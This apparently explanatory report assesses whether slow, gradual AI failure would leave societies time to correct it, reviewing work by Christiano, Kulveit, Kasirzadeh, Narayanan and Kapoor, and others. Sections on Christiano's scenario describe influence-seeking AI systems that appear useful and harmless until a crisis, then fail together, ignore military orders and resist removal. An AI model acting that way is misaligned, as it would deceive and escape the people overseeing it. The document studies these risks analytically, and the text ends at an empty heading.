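# Whether slow AI failure would give societies time to adapt

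## What gradual AI failure is

Gradual AI failure is a loss of human influence or welfare that artificial intelligence (AI) causes over years or decades, without a single decisive event. Writers on AI risk contrast it with a better-known scenario, in which one very capable system surprises its makers and quickly becomes more powerful than everyone else. In the gradual accounts, companies, governments and individuals hand more and more work and judgement to AI systems, usually because the systems do the job well, and later find that they can no longer control the outcome.

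The accounts differ in their mechanism and in how the failure ends. In some, the decline is slow throughout, while in others a long build-up leads to a sudden collapse. How the failure ends matters because a common reply to all of these accounts is that a slow decline leaves time to correct problems.

### Proxies, and the case of recorded crime

Much of the discussion concerns proxies, which are measurable quantities that people use in place of goals that are hard to measure. Safety is hard to measure, for example, so a government may judge its police by the number of crimes they record. An officer can lower that number by preventing crime, or just as effectively, and usually with less work, by leaving crimes out of the records.

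Police crime figures in England and Wales are a well-documented case of a proxy going wrong, apparently without much cheating. *Crime Recording: Making the Victim Count* (2014), an audit of all 43 forces by the national police inspectorate, HMIC, estimated that forces were failing to record 19% of the crimes reported to them, or more than 800,000 a year. The figure was 33% for violence against the person and 26% for sexual offences. It is less clear how much of this came from pursuing targets. Several forces accepted that a culture of targets had distorted their recording in the past, but the inspectors found little hard evidence of dishonest manipulation and mainly blamed weak supervision and poor knowledge of the rules.

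Washington, D.C. supplies a cruder example. An internal police report described by The Washington Times (2026) found that one captain had downgraded 360 theft reports to "taking property without right", an offence left out of the public daily crime report. The captain told investigators that commanders applied extreme pressure at crime briefings. A separate review by the city's inspector general found a "prolonged, systemic breakdown" of the controls on crime statistics but did not indicate fraud or intent (Newsday, 2026). Whatever the motive in each case, downgrading thefts made reported crime look lower without reducing actual crime.

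People in England and Wales noticed the problem and largely fixed it. Recording accuracy rose from 80.5% in 2014 to 92.4% in the inspections of 2021–22, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (2024). Repeated inspections caused much of the improvement, but some forces then began to record doubtful cases as crimes for fear of failing the next one. The inspectorate now estimates that several forces record too many crimes.

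The repair depended on information about crime that did not come from the police forces' own totals. Inspectors could go back to the original reports, and a household survey asks people what crimes they have suffered.

### Christiano's two-part scenario

Police officers find such shortcuts by hand. In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) considered what would happen if machine learning did the searching. Christiano researches AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and the essay describes what he expects if that effort fails.

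Part I of the essay is about proxies. Trial and error can achieve almost any goal that is easy to measure over a short time. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is less useful for helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether the help did him any good. Machine learning tries enormous numbers of strategies and keeps the ones that score well, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between our ability to achieve easily measured goals and our ability to achieve other goals. For example, he expects our ability to reduce reported crime and raise reported satisfaction to grow faster than our ability to prevent crime and improve lives.

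Institutions will use AI to pursue proxies for their goals, and for some time they will benefit. Then pursuing the proxies will stop serving the goals. A company that pursues profit will end up manipulating its customers and capturing its regulators. A police force that tries to reduce complaints will end up suppressing them and hiding its failures. Investors who try to do something useful with their profits will end up with advisers who only persuade them that they have.

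Christiano writes that "for a while" people will overcome these problems by recognising them, improving the proxies and restricting the worst abuses, much as the inspectors did with crime records. But the system keeps growing more complex, until people can no longer fix it directly by reasoning about it. Correction then needs its own trial and error, guided by a measurable target that can also drift. The police forces that over-recorded crime to satisfy their inspectors are a small, entirely human example of this drift. Eventually, millions of automated systems, each pursuing some simple goal, work against any large attempt at repair.

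People living through this decline would struggle to make sense of it. Christiano imagines a public with a vague sense that something has gone wrong and reform movements that push for unhelpful changes. A state that did slow AI down would fall behind its rivals economically and militarily. Educated opinion would remain divided, partly because people would get richer for a while and partly because the early stages would resemble familiar problems such as corporate lobbying. Most people might never agree that things had gone badly wrong.

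Part II adds influence-seeking systems, meaning AI systems that act to gain or keep influence, whatever task people gave them. Training does not obviously weed them out, because it favours whatever performs well, and a system that wanted influence would have good reason to perform well, since useful systems get more responsibility. Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce such a system. Influence is useful for a great many goals, which suggests the behaviour could be common. But developers improve successful systems a little at a time, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to gain anything by pretending. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, but this is a judgement about how training works, and he offers no measurements to support it.

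In the early years, influence-seeking systems would make themselves useful and look harmless. Occasionally one would fail openly. For example, an automated company might take the money and disappear. People would understand the danger in general terms but not know how large it was. They might therefore wait for a warning shot, a harmful event small enough to survive and clear enough to prompt a response. But if they were good at stopping small failures, a medium-sized one that could serve as that warning might never come.

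Meanwhile dependence on automation would grow until society could not recover if many systems failed together. Influence-seeking systems would then have more to gain from a breakdown than from continued good behaviour. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack would set off a few failures, which would worsen the disturbance and cause more systems to stop behaving as intended. Afterwards people could probably not get rid of the influence-seeking systems. Christiano also sketches a quieter version, in which military leaders issue an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. He adds that defences would also have to be largely automated, and so would be open to the same pressures.

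Only the failure in Part I is slow throughout. In Part II, AI systems gain influence slowly, but most of the harm comes at once and leaves no opportunity to correct course. There might be fairly little damage in the years before then. Christiano thinks both problems are worse when progress is fast, but says he is scared "even if we have several years".

### Gradual disempowerment

Influence-seeking may not even be necessary. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that replacing human labour and judgement with AI could end human influence over the economy, culture and states even if no AI system tries to take power. Each system might do just what its owner asked. The argument consists of six claims:

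1. Economies, governments and other large social systems now serve human preferences fairly well, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, people lose some of their hold on them, and the results may drift away from what people want.
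4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company can turn money into political influence, for example, and political influence into more money.
6. If several systems drift far enough together, humans will be unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and may be unable even to keep themselves alive.

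The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Wages have made up around 60% of American economic output for over a century, according to figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite, and consumer spending accounts for around 70%. Firms need workers, and workers decide much of what firms produce by how they spend their pay. Governments likewise need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Nobody has seen an advanced society without this dependence, so there is no direct evidence of how one would behave. The nearest example is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar revenue instead of taxing its citizens and can more easily ignore them. The analogy is partial at best, since even a rentier state needs people to staff its army and police.

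Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of the outcome. In one, relative disempowerment, people keep or increase their wealth while their share of influence shrinks. The economy booms, public services may improve and crime may fall. Human-made culture might flourish more than ever and still matter less and less, as they suggest has happened to many Indigenous cultures in North America. Elections continue, but AI systems draft the laws, advise on them and carry them out, and security forces that no longer depend on human recruits can prevent any protest.

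Absolute disempowerment means that people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich by standard measures. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Markets might stop supplying some necessities because human customers made up too little of the demand. A state in such an economy could treat its citizens as a nuisance to manage.

People would probably notice absolute disempowerment because it would be painful, but relative disempowerment need not hurt at all, and the usual economic statistics could improve throughout. The paper therefore proposes new measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the share of widely consumed culture that humans still produce. It considers intervention possible now, but warns that the process may subvert the means by which societies normally correct their course.

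### Smaller harms and a final shock

A third mechanism combines a slow decline with a crash, and again requires no AI system that seeks influence. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could destroy civilisation or permanently cripple it. Under the decisive hypothesis, the cause is a single abrupt event, typically brought about by one superintelligent system. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. These smaller disruptions are harms that AI ethics researchers already study, such as manipulation, security breaches, surveillance and job losses.

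Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fabricated video and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals use networked household devices to attack infrastructure. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents, and the blackout does so much damage because these problems have already weakened society. Already unstable financial markets collapse. People who have stopped trusting what they read and hear cannot agree on what is happening, governments are too busy with their own emergencies to act together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

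In this model, each disruption at first spreads through particular sectors, and the disruptions then amplify one another where those sectors interact. As they accumulate, society becomes less able to correct itself. Kasirzadeh draws the path as a zigzag, with fragility rising overall despite partial recoveries. If that is right, a society could repair one harm after another and still be getting weaker.

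One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier one, citing the spread and disruption of COVID-19. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can travel quickly between countries and sectors, but much weaker evidence for a collapse without recovery, because economies and supply chains recovered. Kasirzadeh does not specify where the critical thresholds lie, and calls for simulations to test and refine the hypothesis.

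### The objection from slowness

The objection to these accounts, called the adaptation argument in this report, is that a decline lasting years or decades would give people time to notice it. They would then probably change their rules, technology or behaviour before it became catastrophic, as they did with email spam and air pollution.

The argument holds only if societies can usually detect the harm, agree on a remedy and carry it out before the point of irreversibility, after which no effort a society could sustain would undo the damage. The decline could itself prevent this response. Indicators might keep improving while conditions worsened, or people might see the trouble clearly but no longer have the power to act. If the end is sudden, as in Christiano's Part II and Kasirzadeh's story, the remedy has to be in place before the shock, when most of the harm has yet to occur.

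## The argument that slowness allows adaptation

In its short form, the adaptation argument is a single sentence: a decline that takes decades leaves time to correct it. That sentence skips several steps. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. The decline takes years or decades.
2. People perceive it as harm while it is under way.
3. Those who perceive it can act together.
4. Their remedies work.
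5. The remedies arrive before the point of irreversibility.

If all five premises are true, societies will correct gradual AI failure before it becomes catastrophic. Defenders of the argument claim only that societies probably will, so they need it to be probable that all five are true together.

Only premise 1 concerns speed, and a slow decline can still continue to the end if any of the other premises is false. People have no reason to correct a harm they don't perceive, and those living through relative disempowerment, for example, may see nothing wrong. If they do perceive the harm, they may be unable to act together. A company's directors may dislike handing decisions to AI but do it anyway because their rivals have. If people do act together, they may choose a remedy that fails. A law that requires a person to approve every AI decision achieves little if that person approves everything.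 Even a good remedy is useless after the point of irreversibility, which in Kasirzadeh's story could be the day of the blackout.

A society that met the other four conditions would save itself however fast the decline was. Slowness (premise 1) matters because it makes some of those conditions easier to meet, above all that remedies arrive in time (premise 5). But it can also make it less probable that the society notices the decline (premise 2), because slow change is often harder to perceive than fast change.

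Moderate doubts about each premise also add up. Suppose that the decline is slow and that each of the other four premises has an 80% chance of being true if the ones before it are. The chance that all four hold is then 0.8⁴, or about 41%. A defender can answer that a slow decline allows more than one attempt at correction. If each attempt had only a 30% chance of success, and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of five would succeed is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. These probabilities are invented for illustration. The 83% figure also depends on society being as capable on the fifth attempt as on the first, whereas Christiano and Kasirzadeh both describe declines in which the ability to correct mistakes falls.

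Critics dispute different premises of the argument. Some say that people get used to harm and so will not perceive the decline as harm (premise 2). Others, who point to competition, accept that people will see the trouble but deny that they can act together (premise 3). Dependence on AI threatens both the remedies and their timing (premises 4 and 5), because a society that cannot run without AI may find every effective remedy too damaging to adopt, and it has less time to act as its dependence grows. If the remedies rely on AI systems, they may fail for the same reasons as the systems they are supposed to correct (premise 4). People who rely on AI to monitor for harm may also fail to perceive it (premise 2).

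### Slow diffusion

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the most developed case for expecting AI's effects to be slow. In calling AI "normal", they compare it with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but took decades to do it and left people in control.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into four stages. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of that use, which may require changes to organisations, laws and social norms. Most of the benefits and harms come from the use of AI, so a sudden advance in a laboratory need not cause a sudden change outside it. They consider this argument valid even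 if progress in methods becomes arbitrarily fast.

Electrification is their main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners who installed electric motors gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, reorganised the work and changed how they hired and trained people. They could only learn how by experimenting.

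Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. More complex models are harder to test. A tool for predicting sepsis, made by the health software company Epic, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to use, among other inputs, whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet made the diagnosis.

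Besides postponing harm, slow adoption gives organisations that introduce AI in stages a chance to find errors in each stage before they begin the next. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system would have to prove reliable in less critical work before anyone trusted it with important decisions. They also cite the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices to which automated trading apparently contributed. The crash led to new curbs on trading, including circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically.

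This kind of filter catches unreliable systems, but it may do little against gradual disempowerment, because the systems involved could pass every test. Narayanan and Kapoor respond to that worry separately, by arguing that people will remain necessary. They expect people to move to new tasks as machines take over existing ones, and more and more jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. Companies would have a commercial reason to keep people in control, because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes. If they are right, workers will keep much of the influence over the economy that Kulveit and colleagues fear they will lose. But their argument depends on a forecast about what AI will be unable to do without people, and the history of electrification cannot settle that.

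The evidence on the speed of adoption is also becoming outdated. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They predicted that diffusion would stay slow in high-consequence tasks. By December 2026, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky were warning in *Load-Bearing* that AI was rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of critical infrastructure in the United States, and that adoption was outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. Their judgement covers only critical infrastructure, but the argument that safety concerns slow adoption should apply most strongly there.

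A more basic difficulty is that slow organisations are also slow to regulate. If institutional inertia delays both the adoption of AI and the response to it by 20 years, society has gained nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that regulation often lags behind technology, and they give social media as an example. Feed algorithms are a kind of AI, and competition from TikTok pushed other companies to rely on them more. Market forces did not align the companies' revenues with the public good, and regulators were slow to act. Investigators can usually trace the cause of a car crash, but researchers still disagree about which social problems the feeds have caused. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. They exclude military AI from their analysis.

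Their later essay with Rishi Bommasani, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), puts more weight on what institutions must do with the time. It sorts views of AI by how seriously people take its potential to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles between a new capability and its effects. People who take only the potential seriously expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles, while those who take only the obstacles seriously defend professions and rules as they stand. The missing quadrant consists of people who take both seriously, and the three writers think too few people work from that position.

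They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect the pace of AI's effects on society to depend on how fast people and organisations change. They describe existing institutions as an important source of stability, but one in need of serious reform. They also want a broad set of defences against AI risks, with resilience, "the most neglected component today", becoming central. This supports the adaptation argument with a major qualification, since societies may have time to adapt but their institutions, in their present state, may not use it well.

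### Resistance as negative feedback

Narayanan and Kapoor mostly discuss how organisations adopt technology. Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that accounts of gradual failure also leave out most of what people do when technology disrupts their lives. In the accounts of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, he finds only feedback that makes the risks worse, and no negative feedback, in which a growing harm produces forces that reduce it. As he reads them, society slides towards catastrophe with little meaningful opposition.

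People respond to what they believe is happening, and their response can change the outcome. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. A widespread belief that AI is taking control of society could instead prevent that outcome by leading to restrictions on AI. Jedlička calls an extreme case of this a "social singularity", in which the expected arrival of transformative AI disrupts social life enough to redirect AI's development.

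Warnings could repair a weak point in the adaptation argument, because people who act on them do not have to wait until the harm is painful or even visible. The essays about gradual failure might help to prevent it by serving as warnings.

Interpretations can also lead people to organise. English textile workers known as the Luddites broke machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike partly over the use of AI. Jedlička expects stronger resistance as AI spreads, partly because many of the workers it threatens are highly skilled and may be better placed to organise. He also expects some people to react against systems that seem to restrict their freedom, while others become attached to AI and defend it. Countries will differ too. The European Union has stricter AI laws and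 a stronger tradition of social protection than the United States, and China's government controls both companies and public debate more tightly. He therefore thinks countries are more likely to follow diverging paths than to slide into disempowerment together.

The criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh's zigzag path includes partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but think automated security forces could prevent it. Jedlička knows of this claim but thinks they treat conflict only in passing. The disagreement is about timing. Workers who can still stop production by striking have far more power than people whose labour nobody needs, so early resistance could succeed where the same resistance 20 years later would not.

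Jedlička's own examples show that resistance can fail to correct the problem. The direct impact of the Luddites and the Swing rioters was often short-lived. He accepts that the outcome of a major conflict over AI would be uncertain, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order and delay change for decades. He can also imagine events following the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. His argument makes a smooth, unopposed decline less plausible, but a turbulent decline could still lead to the same outcome.

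He also warns against survivorship bias, the error of judging a danger only from cases that turned out well enough to study. Societies have often escaped traps created by their technologies, but a civilisation that failed to escape a fatal one would leave nobody to record it. Jedlička sees "no assurance" that people would be as fortunate with systems more intelligent than they are.

### A cycle of adaptation

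Resistance shows that people can respond, but not what they should do. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a framework for finding practical responses. It uses "adaptation" more narrowly than the adaptation argument does, to mean reducing the harm from a given AI capability without changing the capability or how widely it has spread. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests, or restricting who can use it, therefore does not count. Climate policy has a similar distinction between cutting emissions and building flood defences.

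They accept that restrictions on AI remain crucial, but expect them to become less feasible as powerful models get cheaper to train, because more organisations will be able to build them and it will be harder to control them all. By one estimate, OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

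Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm has a wider impact. Societies can adapt by intervening before each of the last three steps. Avoidance makes the dangerous use less common, defence makes it less likely to cause the initial harm, and remedy limits the wider impact.

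Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends deceptive messages tailored to particular people. A criminal might use AI to write such messages to employees of an arms manufacturer, gain access to secret designs and sell them to a foreign state, which could then copy a weapon or learn its weaknesses.

- **Avoidance:** The company makes its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and governments create a credible threat of punishment.
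- **Defence:** The company trains employees to recognise the messages and installs tools that flag suspicious ones. It also limits access to the most sensitive files to a few people, who need a colleague's approval to open them.
- **Remedy:** The company keeps some false documents on its servers, so that the buyer cannot trust what it has bought. Governments can also make it less attractive for people with relevant expertise to go and work for the buyer, since the documents may be of little use without them.

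To find and maintain such measures, a society has to repeatedly identify and assess the risks, do the same for possible responses, implement the best responses, and measure how well they work. The results inform the next assessment of the risks. Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it has a strong capacity to carry out this cycle.

"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" also applies its framework to a case much closer to gradual AI failure, in which institutions hand important decisions to AI until people can no longer oversee them effectively. Avoidance could mean banning automated decisions in certain high-stakes roles until the systems have proved trustworthy, much as regulators require trials of new medicines. Defence could include human approval of critical decisions, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. As a remedy, government agencies could remove harmful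 AI decision-makers from powerful positions, as antitrust agencies act against companies that harm consumers.

The cycle is harder to carry out here than with phishing. A company that loses its secrets knows it has a problem and wants to solve it. An institution that relies too heavily on AI may be saving money, and nobody involved need intend any harm. Its oversight may also weaken as AI systems produce work and audit records that people struggle to check, so it comes to rely on AI auditors too. Human approval may not help much. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that requiring people to review every decision removes most of the benefit of automation, so reviewers start approving decisions without checking them, or less careful competitors win. They prefer periodic audits, monitoring that alerts people to unusual events, and strict limits on what each system can access.

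Bernardi and colleagues identify further obstacles at each stage of the cycle. AI often contributes to harm indirectly, through causes much more diffuse than those linking smoking to disease. Even with smoking, societies took decades to act after people widely understood the danger. Governments may lack the expertise or international agreements they need. Some harms may also become harder to reverse while societies prepare a response. For example, labour market disruption could cause mass dissatisfaction and then political instability, which would be much harder to deal with than the early stages of automation.

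### Possible, likely and automatic

Discussions of adaptation often don't distinguish between three claims. The first is that adaptation is possible, meaning that some measures would work if societies took them in time. The second is that adaptation is likely, because societies will take enough of those measures. The third and strongest is that adaptation is automatic and will happen without deliberate effort. The argument that slowness allows adaptation depends on the second claim.

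Bernardi and colleagues support only the claim that adaptation is possible. They write that society "typically adapts" to the risks of new technologies, and cite the fall in pedestrian collisions and smoking in the United Kingdom. But those are past cases, and deliberate measures such as speed limits and road safety campaigns contributed to the fall in pedestrian deaths. For advanced AI, Bernardi and colleagues expect some adaptation by default, but they expect sufficient adaptation to require deliberate action, foresight and considerable investment. They do not estimate whether societies will make that effort. Even their support for possibility is limited. They identify several places to intervene but do not show that intervening there would be enough, and they offer their interventions as illustrations, making no claims about the merits of any particular one.

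Other writers claim that a response is likely. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because he expects that "we'll act to mitigate the risks". He still thinks the danger deserves study. Narayanan and Kapoor give more reasons to expect a response, including commercial incentives and the record of safety regulation in industries such as aviation. Continued human control is roughly the median outcome they expect, though they give no probabilities.

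Commercial incentives come closest of these reasons to making adaptation automatic, because companies would control their AI systems for profit. The profit motive can work when a failure hurts the company that caused it, but works badly when other people bear the harm, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recognise in their discussion of social media. By 2026, Kapoor and colleagues were writing that adaptation would require "dramatic institutional change". In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey of experts the same year, *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change*, the vast majority of respondents said that people need to build a highly coordinated infrastructure for resilience. The survey is evidence of what experts want societies to do, but gives little indication of whether societies will do it.

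If societies usually adapt because some people are alarmed enough to campaign, legislate and invest, then widespread belief that adaptation happens automatically would make it less likely.

### Resilience and how to measure it

If the argument depends so heavily on resilience, it would help to know how much resilience a society has. The word has several meanings. Narayanan and Kapoor borrow a definition from Marchant and Stevens, who call it "the capacity of a system to deal with harm" and add that a resilient system keeps its essential functions through a shock. Bernardi and colleagues use the word to mean the capacity to adapt, which may involve changing those functions.

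Narayanan and Kapoor recommend acting before harms occur to limit the damage they do. They would protect foundations of democracy such as a free press, build technical expertise in government, set up early warning systems, and require incident reporting. They expect these policies to help however AI develops. They are more cautious about promoting open models and spreading authority among several regulators. These measures would prevent any one company or agency from becoming a single point of failure, but they might make a superintelligent system harder to control.

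Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". This large, deliberate effort is some evidence that societies will try to adapt. But without a way to measure resilience, it is hard to tell whether the spending makes them more resilient.

The World Risk Poll Resilience Index, used in Lloyd's Register Foundation's *A resilient life* (2026), measures how well people and communities can cope with and recover from many kinds of shock. For AI in particular, *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes three groups of indicators. Vulnerability covers background conditions that expose a country to harm, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers resources for an immediate response, such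 as cybersecurity staff and stockpiles of medicines. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term policies, such as training more specialists and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia using public data. They found some possible improvements, including better stockpiles for health emergencies and closer adherence to good cybersecurity practice across government. But they could not say whether Australia was resilient enough, because they had no defined standard and no comparable scores for other countries. Much of the data consisted of international rankings, in which a country can place above its neighbours even when all of them are badly prepared. Up-to-date figures were often hard to find, and the framework describes a country's resilience at one moment, although that resilience keeps changing.

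The trial covered cyber, chemical and biological attacks, and Gandhi and colleagues say that future versions should cover more risks. The gap is serious for gradual AI failure because a country could have full stockpiles and well-defended networks, and recover quickly from every attack, while AI systems took over most of its important decisions. To detect that, researchers would need to spend many years tracking measures of human influence like those Kulveit and colleagues propose.

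## How much time correction needs

A decline that lasts thirty years sounds slow, but a society that needs forty years to respond to it will still be too late. The length of the decline therefore matters only in comparison with the response lag, the time from the start of a harm to an effective remedy. The lag has three parts, because people have to detect the harm, decide what to do and implement the decision. If *T* is the time from the start of the harm to the point of irreversibility, correction can succeed only if

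detection + decision + implementation < *T*.

A society can meet this condition even when a harm is very fast. Stock exchange circuit breakers work because regulators decided in advance when to halt trading, so almost no time passes between detecting a crash and acting on it.

The faster a harm grows, the less time people have to correct it after they notice it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a harm grows exponentially and people notice it at one tenth of the level at which it becomes irreversible. It will reach that level after about 3.3 more doublings (log₂ 10). People would have about 6.6 years to decide on a remedy and implement it if the harm doubles every two years, but about 1.7 years if it doubles every six months.

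Better detection helps less than one might expect. If people noticed the harm at one hundredth of its irreversible level instead of one tenth, the time left would only double, to 13.3 years in the slower case and 3.3 in the faster one. A crude measure that halved the growth rate as soon as people noticed the harm would also double the time left.

The exponential curve is an assumption. If a harm instead grew by the same amount each year and reached one tenth of its irreversible level after one year, it would take nine more years to become irreversible. Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe harms that reinforce one another, which makes accelerating growth plausible, but nobody has measured the rate.

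### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The decision stage alone can take longer than all but the longest of these periods. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control. They had been discussing the subject for 13 years, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026). They have until 2028 to draft a text and have not decided whether it will be binding.

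If people had noticed the hypothetical harm at one tenth of its irreversible level when these talks began, the slower version would have become irreversible about halfway through the talks, and the faster version before the end of the second year. To have 13 years to decide, they would have had to notice the slower version at about one ninetieth of its irreversible level, and the faster version at about one 67-millionth, a level no monitoring could detect.

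The talks were slow partly because of their rules. They take place under a convention with 128 member countries that decides by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries proposed negotiating a rulebook, but the proposal failed, and activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Frederico Meyer, the ambassador of Brazil, one of the seven, said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

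This case is probably slower than most because few subjects combine a consensus rule with military rivalry. A national regulator can act without the agreement of 127 other countries. Governments also began talking early. Activists say armed drones have already attacked targets independently in a few conflicts, but ABC News reports that widespread use has not begun. Rules could therefore still be agreed in time, although campaigners worry that the weapons will soon be too common to regulate easily.

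### The Collingridge dilemma

The drawback of starting early is that people know less about what they are trying to control. This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, the British scholar of technology policy who made it famous in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can change a technology but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are apparent, control has become "costly and slow", as Collingridge put it in a passage quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

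In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Croy (1996) explains Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. Decades later the harms were obvious, but so many other technologies had come to depend on the car that changing it meant changing them too.

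The dilemma makes the lag condition harder to meet, because a delay in one stage can lengthen another. If a government waits five years for better evidence, its remedy may also take longer to implement because reversal has become more expensive.

Collingridge recommended choosing decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. Genus and Stirling list features that make a technology hard to correct, including long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. A hospital follows Collingridge's advice if it tries an AI scheduling system in one ward and keeps staff who can do the work by hand. If every hospital in a country moves to one shared system and dismisses its schedulers, a mistake will take far longer to undo.

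Croy objects that keeping mistakes correctable costs money, and that nobody can tell how much to spend without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. Collingridge considered such predictions impossible for a new technology, but Croy replies that prediction comes in degrees. People in 1990 could not foresee every effect of electric cars, but they could predict far more about them than people in 1908 could about cars in general. Croy argues that for much of the life of most technologies, governments know some of the effects early enough to act on them.

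The record since 1980 partly supports Croy. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that industrial democracies have controlled many technological risks well, often because new technologies caused harm in familiar ways. A new kind of factory, for example, still emits known pollutants. In other cases people understood the risks poorly but had strong means of control. Nuclear power and aviation depend on fairly few, technically competent organisations, which could build in several layers of protection. A small research community that relied on public funding carried out the early experiments in combining DNA from different organisms, so a moratorium was feasible while experts assessed the danger.

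Regulation usually lagged behind the harm and then caught up. The article counts this pattern as a success only if nature is "sufficiently forgiving", so that nothing collapses or becomes irreversible during the lag. Past successes cannot show that AI will meet this lag condition.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* also identifies three features that have made risks hard to manage: the cause of harm was newly discovered, the harm depended heavily on how people and institutions responded to the technology, and the technology was so diffuse that it was hard to define. It gives AI as an example of a diffuse technology. Gradual disempowerment seems to have all three features. No advanced society has ever stopped needing human labour, so the cause would be new, and the harm would come through the choices of firms, voters and governments across almost every use of AI. AI is also harder to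 control than early DNA research was, because millions of people and organisations decide how to use the most capable models, even though only a few companies develop them.

Societies are in one respect better placed than they were with the car, because Christiano, Kulveit and others have described possible mechanisms of gradual failure before most of the harm has occurred. But their descriptions are too general for a regulator to use in deciding which systems to restrict, or when.

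### Warning shots and speed

A warning shot could settle some of this uncertainty. In *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020), Sam Clarke points out that speed affects both whether people get a warning and whether they can still use it. If AI changes the world very quickly, the first warning shot may be fatal. If the change is slow, there may be no warning shot, or people may ignore it. Clarke suggests that governments and companies would have been more likely to act together on climate change if its effects had appeared faster.

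Slowing a harm down therefore lengthens *T* but may also lengthen detection, which has the opposite effect on the lag condition. A harm that doubles every two years grows by 41% a year, which is hard to miss if anyone is measuring it. One that doubles every 20 years grows by about 3.5% a year, and ordinary year-to-year variation could hide that for a long time. But the slower harm also takes 66 years to grow from a tenth of its irreversible level to that level. Slowness would be a disadvantage overall only if it delayed the response more than it delayed irreversibility, and Clarke offers no evidence that it usually does.

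Clarke is "very uncertain" about the balance, but leans towards thinking that faster change is worse, because institutions move slowly even when they are alarmed. The trade-off therefore weakens the adaptation argument but does not reverse it. Clarke suggests preparing institutions in advance, partly by publishing clear descriptions of what early warning shots would look like. This could reduce the time needed to detect a problem and decide how to respond.

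### When fixing small failures makes things worse

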